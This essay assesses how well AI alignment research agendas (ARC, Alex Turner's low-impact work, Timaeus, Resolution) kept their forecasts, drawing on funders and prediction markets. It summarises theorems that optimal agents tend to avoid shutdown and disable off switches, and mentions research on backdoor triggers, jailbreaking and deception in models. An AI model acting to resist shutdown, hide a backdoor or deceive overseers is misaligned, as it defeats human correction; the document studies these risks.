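This openly stated change of position makes the agenda easier to refute. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess, it can no longer say that the network's behavior was a brute fact. Christiano presented this as good news because ARC would either succeed or fail faster. But the reply addresses Matolcsi's complaint that the goal was vague better than his complaint that nobody knew how to reach it. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

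Matolcsi had also said in advance that he would change his mind if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, which would leave him "extremely impressed and surprised." ARC hasn't done this. In the comments on his 2026 post, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet succeed for even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The largest AlgZoo model mentioned in the discussion has 432 parameters, while the models ARC ultimately wants to explain have trillions.

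### Taking the ten percent apart

Christiano's estimate rests on two bets, which correspond to the two versions of the matching sampling principle. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network was, to which he gives less than even odds. In favor of the second bet, he points out that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Training finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and he hopes a similar search could find their explanations.

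The history of mathematics is weaker support than it sounds, because mathematicians choose which patterns to work on and probably prefer those they have some hope of explaining. Matolcsi also knew of a difficult case, the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids of 1s and −1s. Most mathematicians believe it, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found. The first bet is nearly impossible to lose because a missing explanation might always turn up later.

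These two judgments alone don't produce the 10% estimate. If "very likely" means 90%, the second bet's chance could be anywhere from about 11%, the lowest that allows a total of 10%, to just under 50%. If it is 40%, both bets succeed 36% of the time, and ARC then needs about a 28% chance of doing everything else before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano doesn't say how he divides the odds, so a reader who thinks he is too optimistic can't tell whether they disagree with him about mathematics or about how much time is left.

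He does define the most ambitious goals in a footnote. ARC must be able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, using methods that also work for models trained on real-world data. The explanations must support estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling can't answer. This target is clearer than Wentworth's or MIRI's, but it doesn't specify how large the models must be, who decides whether an explanation is good enough, or when AI will have made ARC's work obsolete.

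The list also leaves out much of alignment, including anomaly detection and a definition of what the AI should aim at, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC could therefore reach its most ambitious goals without answering the question it asked in 2021. For the same reason, Christiano's 10% is hard to compare with the 10–20% that Matolcsi remembered. His estimate may reflect less confidence, or the same confidence about different goals.

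Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If nearly all of that reduction comes from the 10% chance of success, each success removes roughly a fifth of the risk on average. That seems low for a result he says would cut the risk "by a lot". Presumably he is allowing for the chance that someone else would have found the methods anyway, and for the 70–80% of cases in which he expects existing methods to hold up in principle.

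### When the shorter forecast falls due

A single failure would be weak evidence about whether 10% was a fair estimate, so the shorter-term forecast is more useful. Christiano gave 6 to 12 months because ARC is now pursuing a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He had published *Returning to ARC* by August 4, 2026, so the window opens by about February 2027 and closes by about August 2027.

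Christiano calls the chance of learning of a failure in that time "significant", but doesn't say how likely that is or what result would count as failure. His nearest statement to a criterion is that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. That is a sensible rule for dropping a method, but ARC could drop several in a row and still believe in the agenda. Winer's red flag, continued failure on simple examples, has no deadline. Many outsiders would see failing to explain the AlgZoo models by August 2027 as losing the bet, but Christiano hasn't written anything that commits him to agree.

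Someone would have to judge even a claimed success on AlgZoo. One reader of his post replied that they had already explained the 432-parameter network. They supplied an AI-written summary, which stated that a calculation from the weights matched the measured accuracy exactly. The code was private, and an exact match doesn't show that the method would meet ARC's requirements. Christiano says that ARC has a fairly precise sense of what it means by "explain", but part of that meaning is "mechanistic", and Winer says that ARC has no clear definition of that word.

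The forecast is also conditional on failure, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if ARC reported no failure by August 2027. ARC might be on its way to success, or might be failing without knowing it yet. If "significant" means 50% and ARC has a 90% chance of eventually failing, it should have a 45% chance of discovering this within the window. If it doesn't, its chance of eventual success should rise from 10% to about 18%. By Christiano's reasoning, hearing nothing would therefore be mildly good news, but only if ARC would recognize a failure and announce it, and so far it has postponed goals that proved too hard.

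## Smaller agendas that set dates or odds

ARC's shorter-term forecast isn't due until 2027, but some smaller groups set dates that have already passed. Of six agendas that seemed likely to contain forecasts, two do, though neither includes both odds and dates. Alex Turner published odds for his work on low-impact AI, and the founders of Timaeus, a research organization, published dates for an approach called developmental interpretability.

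The other four add little to the record. Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus in 2026, has set a date only for its hiring target. Conjecture, a London company that began in March 2022, seems to have set no odds or deadlines for its early research, though it did grade the results. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed the company's first eight months in *Conjecture*, and a reader praised them for separating "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment". It is unclear whether Stuart Armstrong set dates or odds for his 2019 agenda on deriving an AI's goals from human preferences, or for his company Aligned AI. It is also unclear whether Orthogonal set any for its 2023 proposal to give AI a mathematically specified goal.

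The share across the whole field is probably lower than two out of six, because these six made the list for looking promising. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey, summarizes each group's problem, approach, size and starting date, but not its chance of success. Researchers who publish odds may also be more confident than those who don't, or more comfortable with being graded.

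### Alex Turner's seven probabilities

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, worked on low-impact AI from 2018 to 2022, mostly as a doctoral student. Penalizing an AI for doing anything drastic seemed easier than specifying exactly what it should do, but "drastic" was hard to define. Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changes the world, whereas Turner proposed measuring how much it changes an agent's ability to achieve its goals. For example, a bomb that goes off in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but leaves hardly anyone less able to achieve their goals.

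His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives an agent a main task and some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do after waiting. It then maximizes:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the auxiliary goals

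The penalty treats gains in ability the same as losses. It applies when an agent pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out again, because some goals are now out of reach. It also applies when an agent disables its off switch, because more goals are now within reach. The designer starts with a large penalty weight λ, which makes the agent very cautious, and lowers it until the agent does something useful.

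Turner also tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. He defined power as how well the agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If a goal assigns each of the four states a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice for three-quarters of goals. Turner proved much more general versions of this result.

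He finished *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays on these ideas, in early 2020, and ended it with seven probabilities. They ranged from 25% for the existence of a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe to 95% for his account of how people judge impact. Three of the others were much closer to a forecast of whether the research would matter:

- Some version of AUP solves the problem of side effects for an extremely wide range of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than humans: 65%.
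- Unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves seeking power: 70%.
- If so, an idealized version of AUP prevents catastrophe: 85%.

The last two probabilities imply a chance of at least 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%, that the idealized method would prevent catastrophe. That is very high for an alignment proposal, but nobody can run an idealized method.

None of the seven had a due date or a rule for settling it, so nobody can score them. The first of the three looks wrong so far. AUP worked in tiny grid worlds, and later in a larger, more chaotic game where the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns. But Turner wrote in 2024 that the research had not yet mattered for AGI. He also thought the original examples had become quaint, because a robot built on a language model might break a vase by accident but would probably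 understand that "clean the room" doesn't mean "as fast as possible, whatever you break".

In 2022, Turner looked back on his doctorate and called AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI. He wished he had stopped working on both impact and power-seeking much earlier. By 2024 he sometimes fantasized about retracting his best-known paper on power-seeking, because it might mislead people about how trained systems behave. The paper's theorems describe agents that follow the best possible policy for a given reward. Real training doesn't produce such agents, and Turner came to think it doesn't make the reward the agent's goal either.

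Turner already knew about the first weakness in 2020. In a footnote to the probabilities, he warned that the theorems applied only to optimal behavior in fully observable environments, though he still gave a 75% chance that powerful agents trained on arbitrary rewards would generally try to take over the world. Around that time, another researcher told him that the best policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex, and that studying it would mislead people about real agents. Turner replied that physicists start with spherical cows. He later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been right and that ignoring the argument had made his work "way less impactful".

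He reports that the research was much less useful than he had hoped and clearly explains what led him to change his goal. But neither retrospective revisits the seven probabilities, so readers can't tell which estimates he thinks were badly calibrated when he made them.

Turner did revisit a later forecast. In January 2023 he found that he could make a maze-solving network ignore the cheese it was trained to find by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. He recalls writing down a 60% chance that this technique, now known as steering vectors, would be a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed, and in 2024 he claimed credit for the forecast. If the technique did become a big deal, the forecast's Brier score is 0.16. But he never defined "big deal", and his attempt at Google DeepMind to raise a model's benchmark scores with steering vectors failed. He also chose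 which of his past forecasts to revisit.

### Six months to see whether an idea "has legs"

Developmental interpretability began with a plan on a much shorter timeline. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and their colleagues proposed studying how a neural network's internal structure forms during training, as a biologist might study an embryo, while most researchers in the field study the finished network. They hoped that important structures would appear in sudden phase transitions, so that researchers would know when to look and perhaps when to intervene.

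The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe. It describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of a network's weights against the data. To a good approximation, the learner favors the kind of solution with the lowest free energy:

free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. This λ is unrelated to Turner's. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that its weights can vary a lot without changing what the network does.

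Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a more accurate one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 15. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has a free energy of about 135 and the accurate one about 154, so the learner selects the simple one. With 2,000 examples, the figures are about 238 and 214, so it selects the accurate one. The learner jumps from one to the other at about 1,460 examples, though neither solution changes abruptly at that point.

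Real networks learn by gradient descent, not by weighing every possible parameter setting. Vanessa Kosoy, whose own theory MIRI had supported, reviewed the agenda and called it one of the most interesting in alignment. But she said one of the theory's key missing pieces was how the two kinds of learning are related. The founders had acknowledged this gap in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). They conjectured that most of the sudden changes researchers had seen during training were phase transitions in Watanabe's sense.

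They also listed four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most structure forming gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve too much of the network to be worth isolating. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the whole network. The plan began with six months of sanity checks. The founders expected to know by the end of them whether the idea "has legs", and promised an extended update then.

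This is one of the better forecasts in the field because it has a date, a test and a list of possible bad results. But it gives no numbers, such as how many structures would have to form gradually before transitions were "too infrequent". The founders also described the test less neutrally when they asked for money to run it, writing that they expected the six months to provide enough evidence to confirm that the program was viable.

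Timaeus published the update at the end of February 2024, about a month late, and reported that it had "validated the basic premises". Researchers had learned to estimate the learning coefficient in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient had also revealed transitions in a small language model that weren't visible in its error rate. Both results supported the agenda, but the original plan called for examples in several fields, from vision to code, and the update describes no vision models. The update addresses the worry that transitions might be too infrequent but doesn't settle the other three worries.

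The update also changed a central term. Timaeus began calling the transitions in the small models "developmental stages" because they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. This change comes uncomfortably close to the first failure on the list, since slow stages are harder to tell apart from gradual learning. But Timaeus explained it openly and had a reason to think that training steps are the wrong way to time a stage. The new description also implied a prediction that could have failed. A change in the learning coefficient should mark the boundary of each stage, and something identifiable should form there. By early 2025 Timaeus had matched stages in small language models to particular patterns in the training text, such as common pairs of words. By Lakatos's standard, this looks more like progress than an attempt to rescue the theory.

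The forecast of a verdict within six months was roughly correct. The verdict itself is harder to grade, because the people who wanted the agenda to continue also decided what counted as promising. When the founders asked for money in 2023, they made two longer-term forecasts. They expected the agenda to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years and, if it worked, to become a main branch of the field within a few. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in the same online catalog that lists natural abstractions, estimates that between 10 and 50 people work full time on this kind of research. Whether that makes it a main branch depends on how one defines the term.

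### Timaeus's later deadlines

Timaeus is the most useful case in this group because it kept setting dates after the first test. The table lists its main dated targets after the six-month test.

| Stated | Target | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Analyze GPT-2, an older language model | End of 2024 | Methods reached larger models | Hit |
| Feb 2024 | Have some idea whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | Mid-2024 | The next annual report expects new techniques in 2025, without giving an answer for 2024 | Apparent lapse |
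| Mid-2024 | Submit a paper on many-shot jailbreaking | Early 2025 | Project not done | Reported failure, subject to funding |
| Mid-2024 | Submit a paper on how reversible safety training is | Early 2025 | The final project report does not mention it | Apparent lapse |
| Mid-2024 | Submit a paper on detecting backdoors | May 2025 | Detector not built | Reported failure, subject to funding |
| Mid-2024 | Submit a paper on simplicity and deception | May 2025 | Became a position paper and later applied work | Change of goal |
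| Mid-2024 | Complete a minimal evaluation based on a model's internals | Aug 2025 | Planned work not published | Reported failure, subject to funding |
| Early 2025 | Finish "singular psychometrics" | Mar–Apr 2025 | Not published | Reported failure |
| Feb 2025 | Finish a project on compressing stolen models | Apr 2025 | A closely related paper appeared in Oct 2025 | Probably late |
| Feb 2025 | Extend the methods to models with tens of billions of parameters | End of 2025 | Unclear | Not yet scorable |
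| Feb 2025 | Show concrete safety improvements for frontier models | Aug 2025 to Feb 2026 | No sign of this by June 2026 | Probably missed |

The mid-2024 targets come from Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000 on the funding site Manifund. It proposed using the learning coefficient to find what a model's behavior doesn't show. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger. If the model processes slightly different kinds of text in unexpectedly different ways, measuring the coefficient on each kind might reveal the difference before anyone finds the trigger.

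The request brought in $80,680, about 12% of the target. A strict scorer would void most of these forecasts because they were conditional on money the request didn't raise. But lack of money is only part of the explanation. Hoogland also gave changing priorities as a reason, and Timaeus reported in February 2025 that it had around $2.5 million for that year, nearly four times its Manifund request. Some of that money may have been tied to other projects, but if a group has the money and chooses other research, it should be graded as having changed its plan.

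Timaeus's singular psychometrics project aimed to tell whether a model had memorized a test or learned the underlying skill. In an update written no earlier than late February 2025, Timaeus said the work was in its final stage and on track to finish by the end of March. It never published the project. Hoogland later explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable, and that some of the rest went into a different paper. That is a good reason to drop a project, but the case also shows that researchers' inside view can be unreliable even when work looks about five weeks from completion.

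Hoogland's final report on the grant, from August 2026, is a good example of how to record misses. He went through the four proposed projects one by one and stated plainly that Timaeus had not built the detector or done the jailbreaking study. He noted that someone else had built a successful backdoor detector using a closely related method, which is some evidence that the idea was sound but doesn't make Timaeus's forecast correct. The report arrived about sixteen months after the date Timaeus had given for it, and Hoogland apologized. He could easily have skipped writing it, since the funded work had ended more than a year earlier and Timaeus had merged into Resolution.

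The largest target was assessed much less directly. In early 2025 Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. When Hoogland, Murfet and others announced their new organization in June 2026, they wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet managed to affect how deep learning works at frontier scale. Timaeus was one of those nonprofits. The statement is candid, but they used it to argue for starting something bigger, not to grade Timaeus's earlier forecast, and many readers wouldn't have known about that forecast.

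### Stopping rules

A researcher can add a stopping rule to a forecast, stating what they will do if the forecast turns out wrong. A complete rule includes an observation, a date and an action. For example, a researcher working on AUP could have written, "If no one has used AUP outside simulated environments by the end of 2021, I will move to another problem."

Nobody in this record published a rule that complete. The founders of Timaeus came fairly close. They set a date and listed four kinds of bad result, but didn't commit to giving up if they found one. Wentworth had a rule for switching from theory to building, but it has not appeared in his updates since 2023. A MIRI staff member gave conditions without numbers. Christiano's rule covers single methods, not ARC's whole agenda, and Turner published no rule.

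The contrast between Timaeus and Turner fits the case for stopping rules, although two agendas can't establish it. Timaeus reviewed its assumptions about seven months after publishing them. Turner spent about four years on low-impact AI and, by his own account, avoided the question of whether it would help. He stayed with well-defined problems partly because proving new theorems felt good. In 2022 a colleague, Quintin Pope, showed him a new theory of how values form, and Turner suddenly felt much worse about several older approaches, including AUP, although the theory raised no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had been unable to admit his lack of hope in them until he had something else to hope for.

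If that is common, researchers will tend to report failures when they have a replacement ready rather than when the evidence arrives. A rule written in advance would help because it doesn't depend on how the researcher feels at the time. It would also help outsiders. One donor who supported Timaeus in 2024 said he didn't know the mathematics well enough to judge the approach, but expected the group to recognize a dead end and change direction. With a published rule, he could have relied much less on trust.

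A stopping rule can also prevent useful work. Turner's follow-up to his power-seeking paper came out in 2022, after he wishes he had stopped. It replaced the assumption of optimal behavior with a broader condition, roughly that changing an agent's goal can redirect what it does. Turner thinks this version "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". A rule that ended the work in 2021 might have prevented this better paper. He evidently would have accepted that loss, since he knew about the follow-up when he wrote that he should have stopped sooner.

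A rule also needs to specify which work must stop. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it warned that its first two research directions might not succeed but added that there was "plenty more water in the well". That attitude is reasonable in a rich area of mathematics, but it means that developmental interpretability could fail completely and the group could still move on to the next idea from the same theory. A donor who cares about one idea needs a rule for that idea, while a donor funding the whole program needs to know how many failed ideas would end it. Timaeus never had to settle this because its development tests came out well enough to continue.

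### What a miss means in a portfolio

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research at Resolution, and his co-founders describe their work as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". They know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, and hope that exploring many in parallel will do better. Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with founders from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute. It changed its name two weeks later because a new software verification company was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

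Their launch post lists five areas of interest:

- Scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, for example by having two systems debate.
- Learning theory, including the mathematics behind developmental interpretability.
- Heuristic arguments, the subject of ARC's agenda.
- Game theory, including agent foundations.
- Personas, or the simple patterns that seem to underlie much of a model's behavior.

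Resolution has published no odds for any of its five bets. Suppose for illustration that each has a 10% chance of success and that they are independent. The chance of at least one success would then be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and two more bets of the same quality would raise it to 52%. On average, 4.5 of the five bets would fail, so a director would have no reason to be embarrassed about reporting a failure.

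The result depends heavily on the assumption that the bets are independent. All five, for example, need researchers to finish before superintelligence arrives, and all depend on AI being able to speed up the research. In the table, each bet can succeed only if a shared condition like one of these holds. Each bet's overall chance stays at 10%, while the likelihood of the condition varies.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Each bet's chance if it holds | Correlation between any two bets | Chance of at least one success | Chance of the fifth bet after four fail |
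|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent bets) | 10% | 0 | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.11 | 34% | 6% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.44 | 19% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 1 | 10% | 0% |

In the third row, for example, the chance of at least one success is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. That is less than half the chance if the bets were independent, even though each bet's own odds are the same.

Correlation also changes what people should learn from a failed bet. If the bets are independent, four failures don't change the fifth bet's chance of success, and the organization should carry on with it as before. In the third row, four failures are strong evidence that the shared condition doesn't hold, and the fifth bet's chance falls from 10% to under 1%. An organization that wrongly treats its bets as independent will therefore start out too hopeful and keep going too long after repeated failures.

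The founders' main argument for pursuing the bets together is that they will interact. They point out that debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but training can't reach it, and learning theory might show which outcomes training can reach. A partial success in one area could then fill a gap left by a partial success in another, which could raise the chance of success above the figures in the table. But if debate needs help from learning theory, a failure in learning theory would also make debate less likely to succeed.

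The organization's structure also should reduce some shared risks but creates others. Each research director will have a good deal of freedom over direction, hiring and culture, which should keep one person's mistake from spreading. But all of them will report to Irving, share the same tools for automating research and, at first, depend on one funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers need. The hope is that if one team notices an obstacle to automation, every other team can avoid it. That would reduce the shared risk but wouldn't remove it, since some obstacles may not be solvable in time.

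A portfolio could make misses harder to grade if the list of bets keeps changing. Resolution plans to start with only some of the five areas and says the final set will depend on which directors join. That makes sense for a new organization, but if it can replace failing bets without announcing it, nobody will be able to tell whether "at least one" success came from five bets or fifteen. With fifteen independent bets at 10% each, the chance of at least one success is 79%, so a single success would be much less impressive.

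Negative results raise a similar difficulty. Resolution says one purpose of the grant is to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and its founders say they may need to warn people loudly if they find only obstacles. Because they said this at the outset, reporting an obstacle later wouldn't be a reframing. A proof that training can't reach the safe outcome of a debate would be a real discovery, and it might save other people years. But almost any failed project reveals some obstacle, so Resolution could count any outcome as a success. It could prevent this by stating for each bet which negative result would be worth having, so that a project that just ran out of time or ideas would count as a miss.

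For now, the only forecast from Resolution that an outsider could score is its aim of having 40 to 80 full-time staff by about June 2028. Like MIRI's budgets, this will be easy to check but will give readers very little information about the research. Irving and his colleagues could publish a fixed list of bets, with the odds that each will succeed and the odds that at least one will. Readers could also use these odds to infer how correlated the team thinks the bets are. For example, a team that gives five bets a 10% chance each, but only a 20% chance that at least one succeeds, expects them to tend to fail together.

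## How reviewers, funders and prediction markets judged the agendas

Researchers in this field mostly grade their own forecasts, because few other people follow the work closely. Reviewers, funders and bettors in prediction markets have also judged some of the work, and when they disagree with the researchers, they are usually harsher. But there are few of these outside judgments, hardly any are about forecasts, and several depend on what the researchers told the judge.

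### Reviewers

LessWrong, the web forum where Wentworth and many other alignment theorists post their work, holds a yearly review of old posts. Users nominate posts from an earlier calendar year, spend a month writing reviews and then vote on which were most valuable. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of posts from 2024, argues that somebody has to go back and check whether the posts that excited readers still make sense, because most of the forum's subjects don't allow decisive experiments.

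*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that only 196 of the 4,826 posts users wrote in 2024 received at least one review and a positive vote. Ninety-four people wrote reviews. Kosoy, who has her own theoretical agenda, was one of the most active, so theory gets some expert attention, though from a small circle.

Several users doubted that the process could find failures. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a negative review of a neglected post may help it win. One user wanted a separate contest for popular posts that turned out to be false or confused. Another replied that anyone can already find such posts by comparing a post's original votes with its result in the review.

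That comparison might reveal a bad post, but it doesn't show whether a post's forecasts were right. Wentworth published *The Plan* in December 2021, so it came up for review about a year later, when his five-year forecast of a settled paradigm still had four years to run. The process has no step for reviewing a post again when its forecasts fall due.

The broadest outside survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalog of research agendas with about 800 links. Its editors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to turn into a paper, which puts early theory at a disadvantage. They also used only public information, so secret work like MIRI's 2017 program wouldn't appear at all.

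Arb Research's *Heuristic explanations*, the entry on ARC's agenda, gives ARC's current goal of matching sampling, estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time, and lists four outputs. The editors say they keep track of things that didn't succeed, but they don't grade ARC or mention how far it got with its earlier goals. The space for critiques is blank, and Matolcsi's post on the obstacles ARC faces is listed under outputs, so a reader who looked only under "critiques" would miss it.

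Outsiders who doubt an agenda in advance seldom give odds either, and without a probability or a deadline, their forecasts are no easier to grade than the theorists'. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, praises Christiano but is very skeptical of heuristic arguments, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition, and it expects alignment to go the same way. ARC's 2024 experiment on rare outputs fits this view, since a standard technique beat ARC's method. ARC's 2026 result on random networks fits less well, because there the mathematics improved the algorithm.

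### Funders

Funders have to choose research before anyone knows how it will turn out, so grant records ought to be a good source of outside forecasts. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) graded 23 grants from a fund that supports work on humanity's long-run future. Each grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
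| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they received about 40% of the money. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%, without explaining the lower figure. The share would rise to 74% if all six grants with little information went well. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

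He relied mainly on quick web searches and was at first inclined to treat a lack of online results as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Anyone who judges theorists by their public output is likely to have the same problem, since some of their work, such as Wentworth's unpublished theory, isn't public.

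Sempere kept most of his grades for individual grants private, including those for theory grants, partly because a bad public review could hurt researchers who had taken a reasonable risk. The two he published were for YouTube videos about alignment and a community center in Moscow. He rated the videos more successful than expected because their average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but conceded that what probably mattered was whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change. Counting papers has the same problem, because a theorist can publish more than expected without getting closer to aligning an AI.

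Someone could repeat the exercise for theory alone, because the fund gave reasons for its choices at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers the larger of the two rounds, in which 21 grantees received $875,150. But the exercise would test the fund's expectations rather than the theorists' own forecasts.

Open Philanthropy has a much larger record. Its staff often attach forecasts to a grant, for example that the grantee has a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 true or false.

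The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Refinement accounts for about 0.213 of the score and calibration error for only about 0.004. The staff therefore knew fairly well how often they would be right, but were poor at telling which forecasts would come true. Prieto reports that most forecasts took seconds or minutes, so more effort might have improved them.

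Staff were well calibrated except on their most confident forecasts. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these events, so presumably five happened. If the events were independent and each had a 90% chance, three or more would fail to happen about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence of overconfidence, though it rests on very few forecasts.

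Prieto warns that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it, often using information from the grantee. The staff also hadn't scored 487 overdue forecasts, many because they were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal. So this record has some of the same weaknesses as the theorists' own.

Prieto gives no separate figures for alignment theory, so it is unclear how many, if any, of the 743 scored forecasts were about it. The published examples are about topics such as vaccine trials, caged hens and hiring. One example suggests how a funder could make forecasts about research whose results are hard to define. Staff gave a 75% chance that an expert they trusted would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. Anyone can resolve that forecast by asking the expert, but its value depends on the expert's judgment.

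### Prediction markets

Manifold is a website where users bet play money on questions that other users write. A question's price serves as the crowd's probability, and its author usually decides the answer. Several questions concern these agendas. *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* is about ARC's original goal, and *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is about the method ARC took up in 2022. *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem* concerns the formal theory behind that method.

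Two more prediction markets are useful for comparison. The user tailcalled asked about Wentworth's work in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* is about a former team at OpenAI.

| Question | Traders | Play money bet | Last price found | Answer |
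|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK still a major problem by October 20, 2026 | 30 | 1,117 | 74% | Unclear |
| Natural abstractions has achieved something important by October 20, 2026 | 29 | 6,192 | 27% | Unclear |
| Heuristic arguments substantially advance alignment before 2027 | 5 | 51 | 26% | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Heuristic arguments still an open problem by 2026 | 17 | About 3,000 | Unclear | Yes |
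| Superalignment breakthrough before 2027 | 163 | About 38,000 | Unclear | No |

A market price is informative when many people have a reason to correct it. Only five traders bet on whether heuristic arguments would advance alignment, and their bets totaled about 50 units of play money, while Manifold offers each newcomer 1,000. The 26% price therefore reflects little more than a few people's first guesses. A question about OpenAI by the same author drew more than 30 times as many traders. Even on the natural abstractions question, which attracted more money than the ELK question, tailcalled complained that adding a subsidy had made little difference and considered pushing the price to one extreme to see if anyone was paying attention.

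The other problem is that traders are betting on one person's future opinion, and more traders wouldn't fix that. Someone considering a large bet against natural abstractions first wanted to ask tailcalled about their current feelings. That was a sensible way to win play money, but it had little to do with whether the research was good. *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has* had a better-informed judge, since Pfau was a doctoral student building a benchmark for ELK. He also set a high standard, warning that beating current methods on his benchmark would very likely not be enough for a Yes. But traders still had to guess what Pfau would think, and a different expert might have set a lower standard.

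The rules also show how hard it is to score an agenda that changes its goal. The ELK question resolves No if researchers shift to a much simpler subproblem that they find is the real crux, but Yes if a more general problem absorbs ELK. ARC's move toward estimating a network's behavior could be described either way. One user asked what would happen if ELK remained unsolved but the question's author no longer thought it was crucial. The author would resolve No, though only on strong evidence. A price of 74% therefore implied less than a 26% chance of a solution, because the 26% also included the chance that people would lose interest in ELK.

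The person who wrote the open-problem question took the opposite view, that a problem stays open as long as nobody has an answer, even if nobody wants one anymore. If ARC had abandoned both problems, one question could have resolved No and the other Yes.

The ELK question should probably resolve Yes, because Christiano said in 2026 that he was far from a complete story about how to point at a real diamond. A 74% forecast would then earn a good Brier score of about 0.07. That score wouldn't be very impressive, because predicting that a hard problem will stay unsolved for four years takes little insight.

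The question about heuristic arguments looks likely to resolve No. Its author said it could resolve No if the research succeeded mathematically but people didn't consider the result directly applicable to alignment, and ARC's work on random networks fits that description. But it could also resolve Yes if Christiano publicly stated that the research had substantially advanced alignment, in which case an outside market would be recording a researcher's grade of his own work.

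The open-problem question was to be settled by the opinion of Christiano, his colleague Mark Xu or other knowledgeable researchers. Its creator resolved it Yes after Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that the problem was unsolved. There is no reason to doubt the answer, since Hilton was an excellent source and it was unfavorable to ARC, but the resolution adds almost nothing to what ARC had already reported about itself.

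### How well experts can judge a proposal

An independent judge with plenty of time might still be unable to tell which research will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the related question of whether experts agree about which proposals are better. They used an AI model to write AI safety research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

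Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments made with "strong" confidence, which were fewer than one in five. To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

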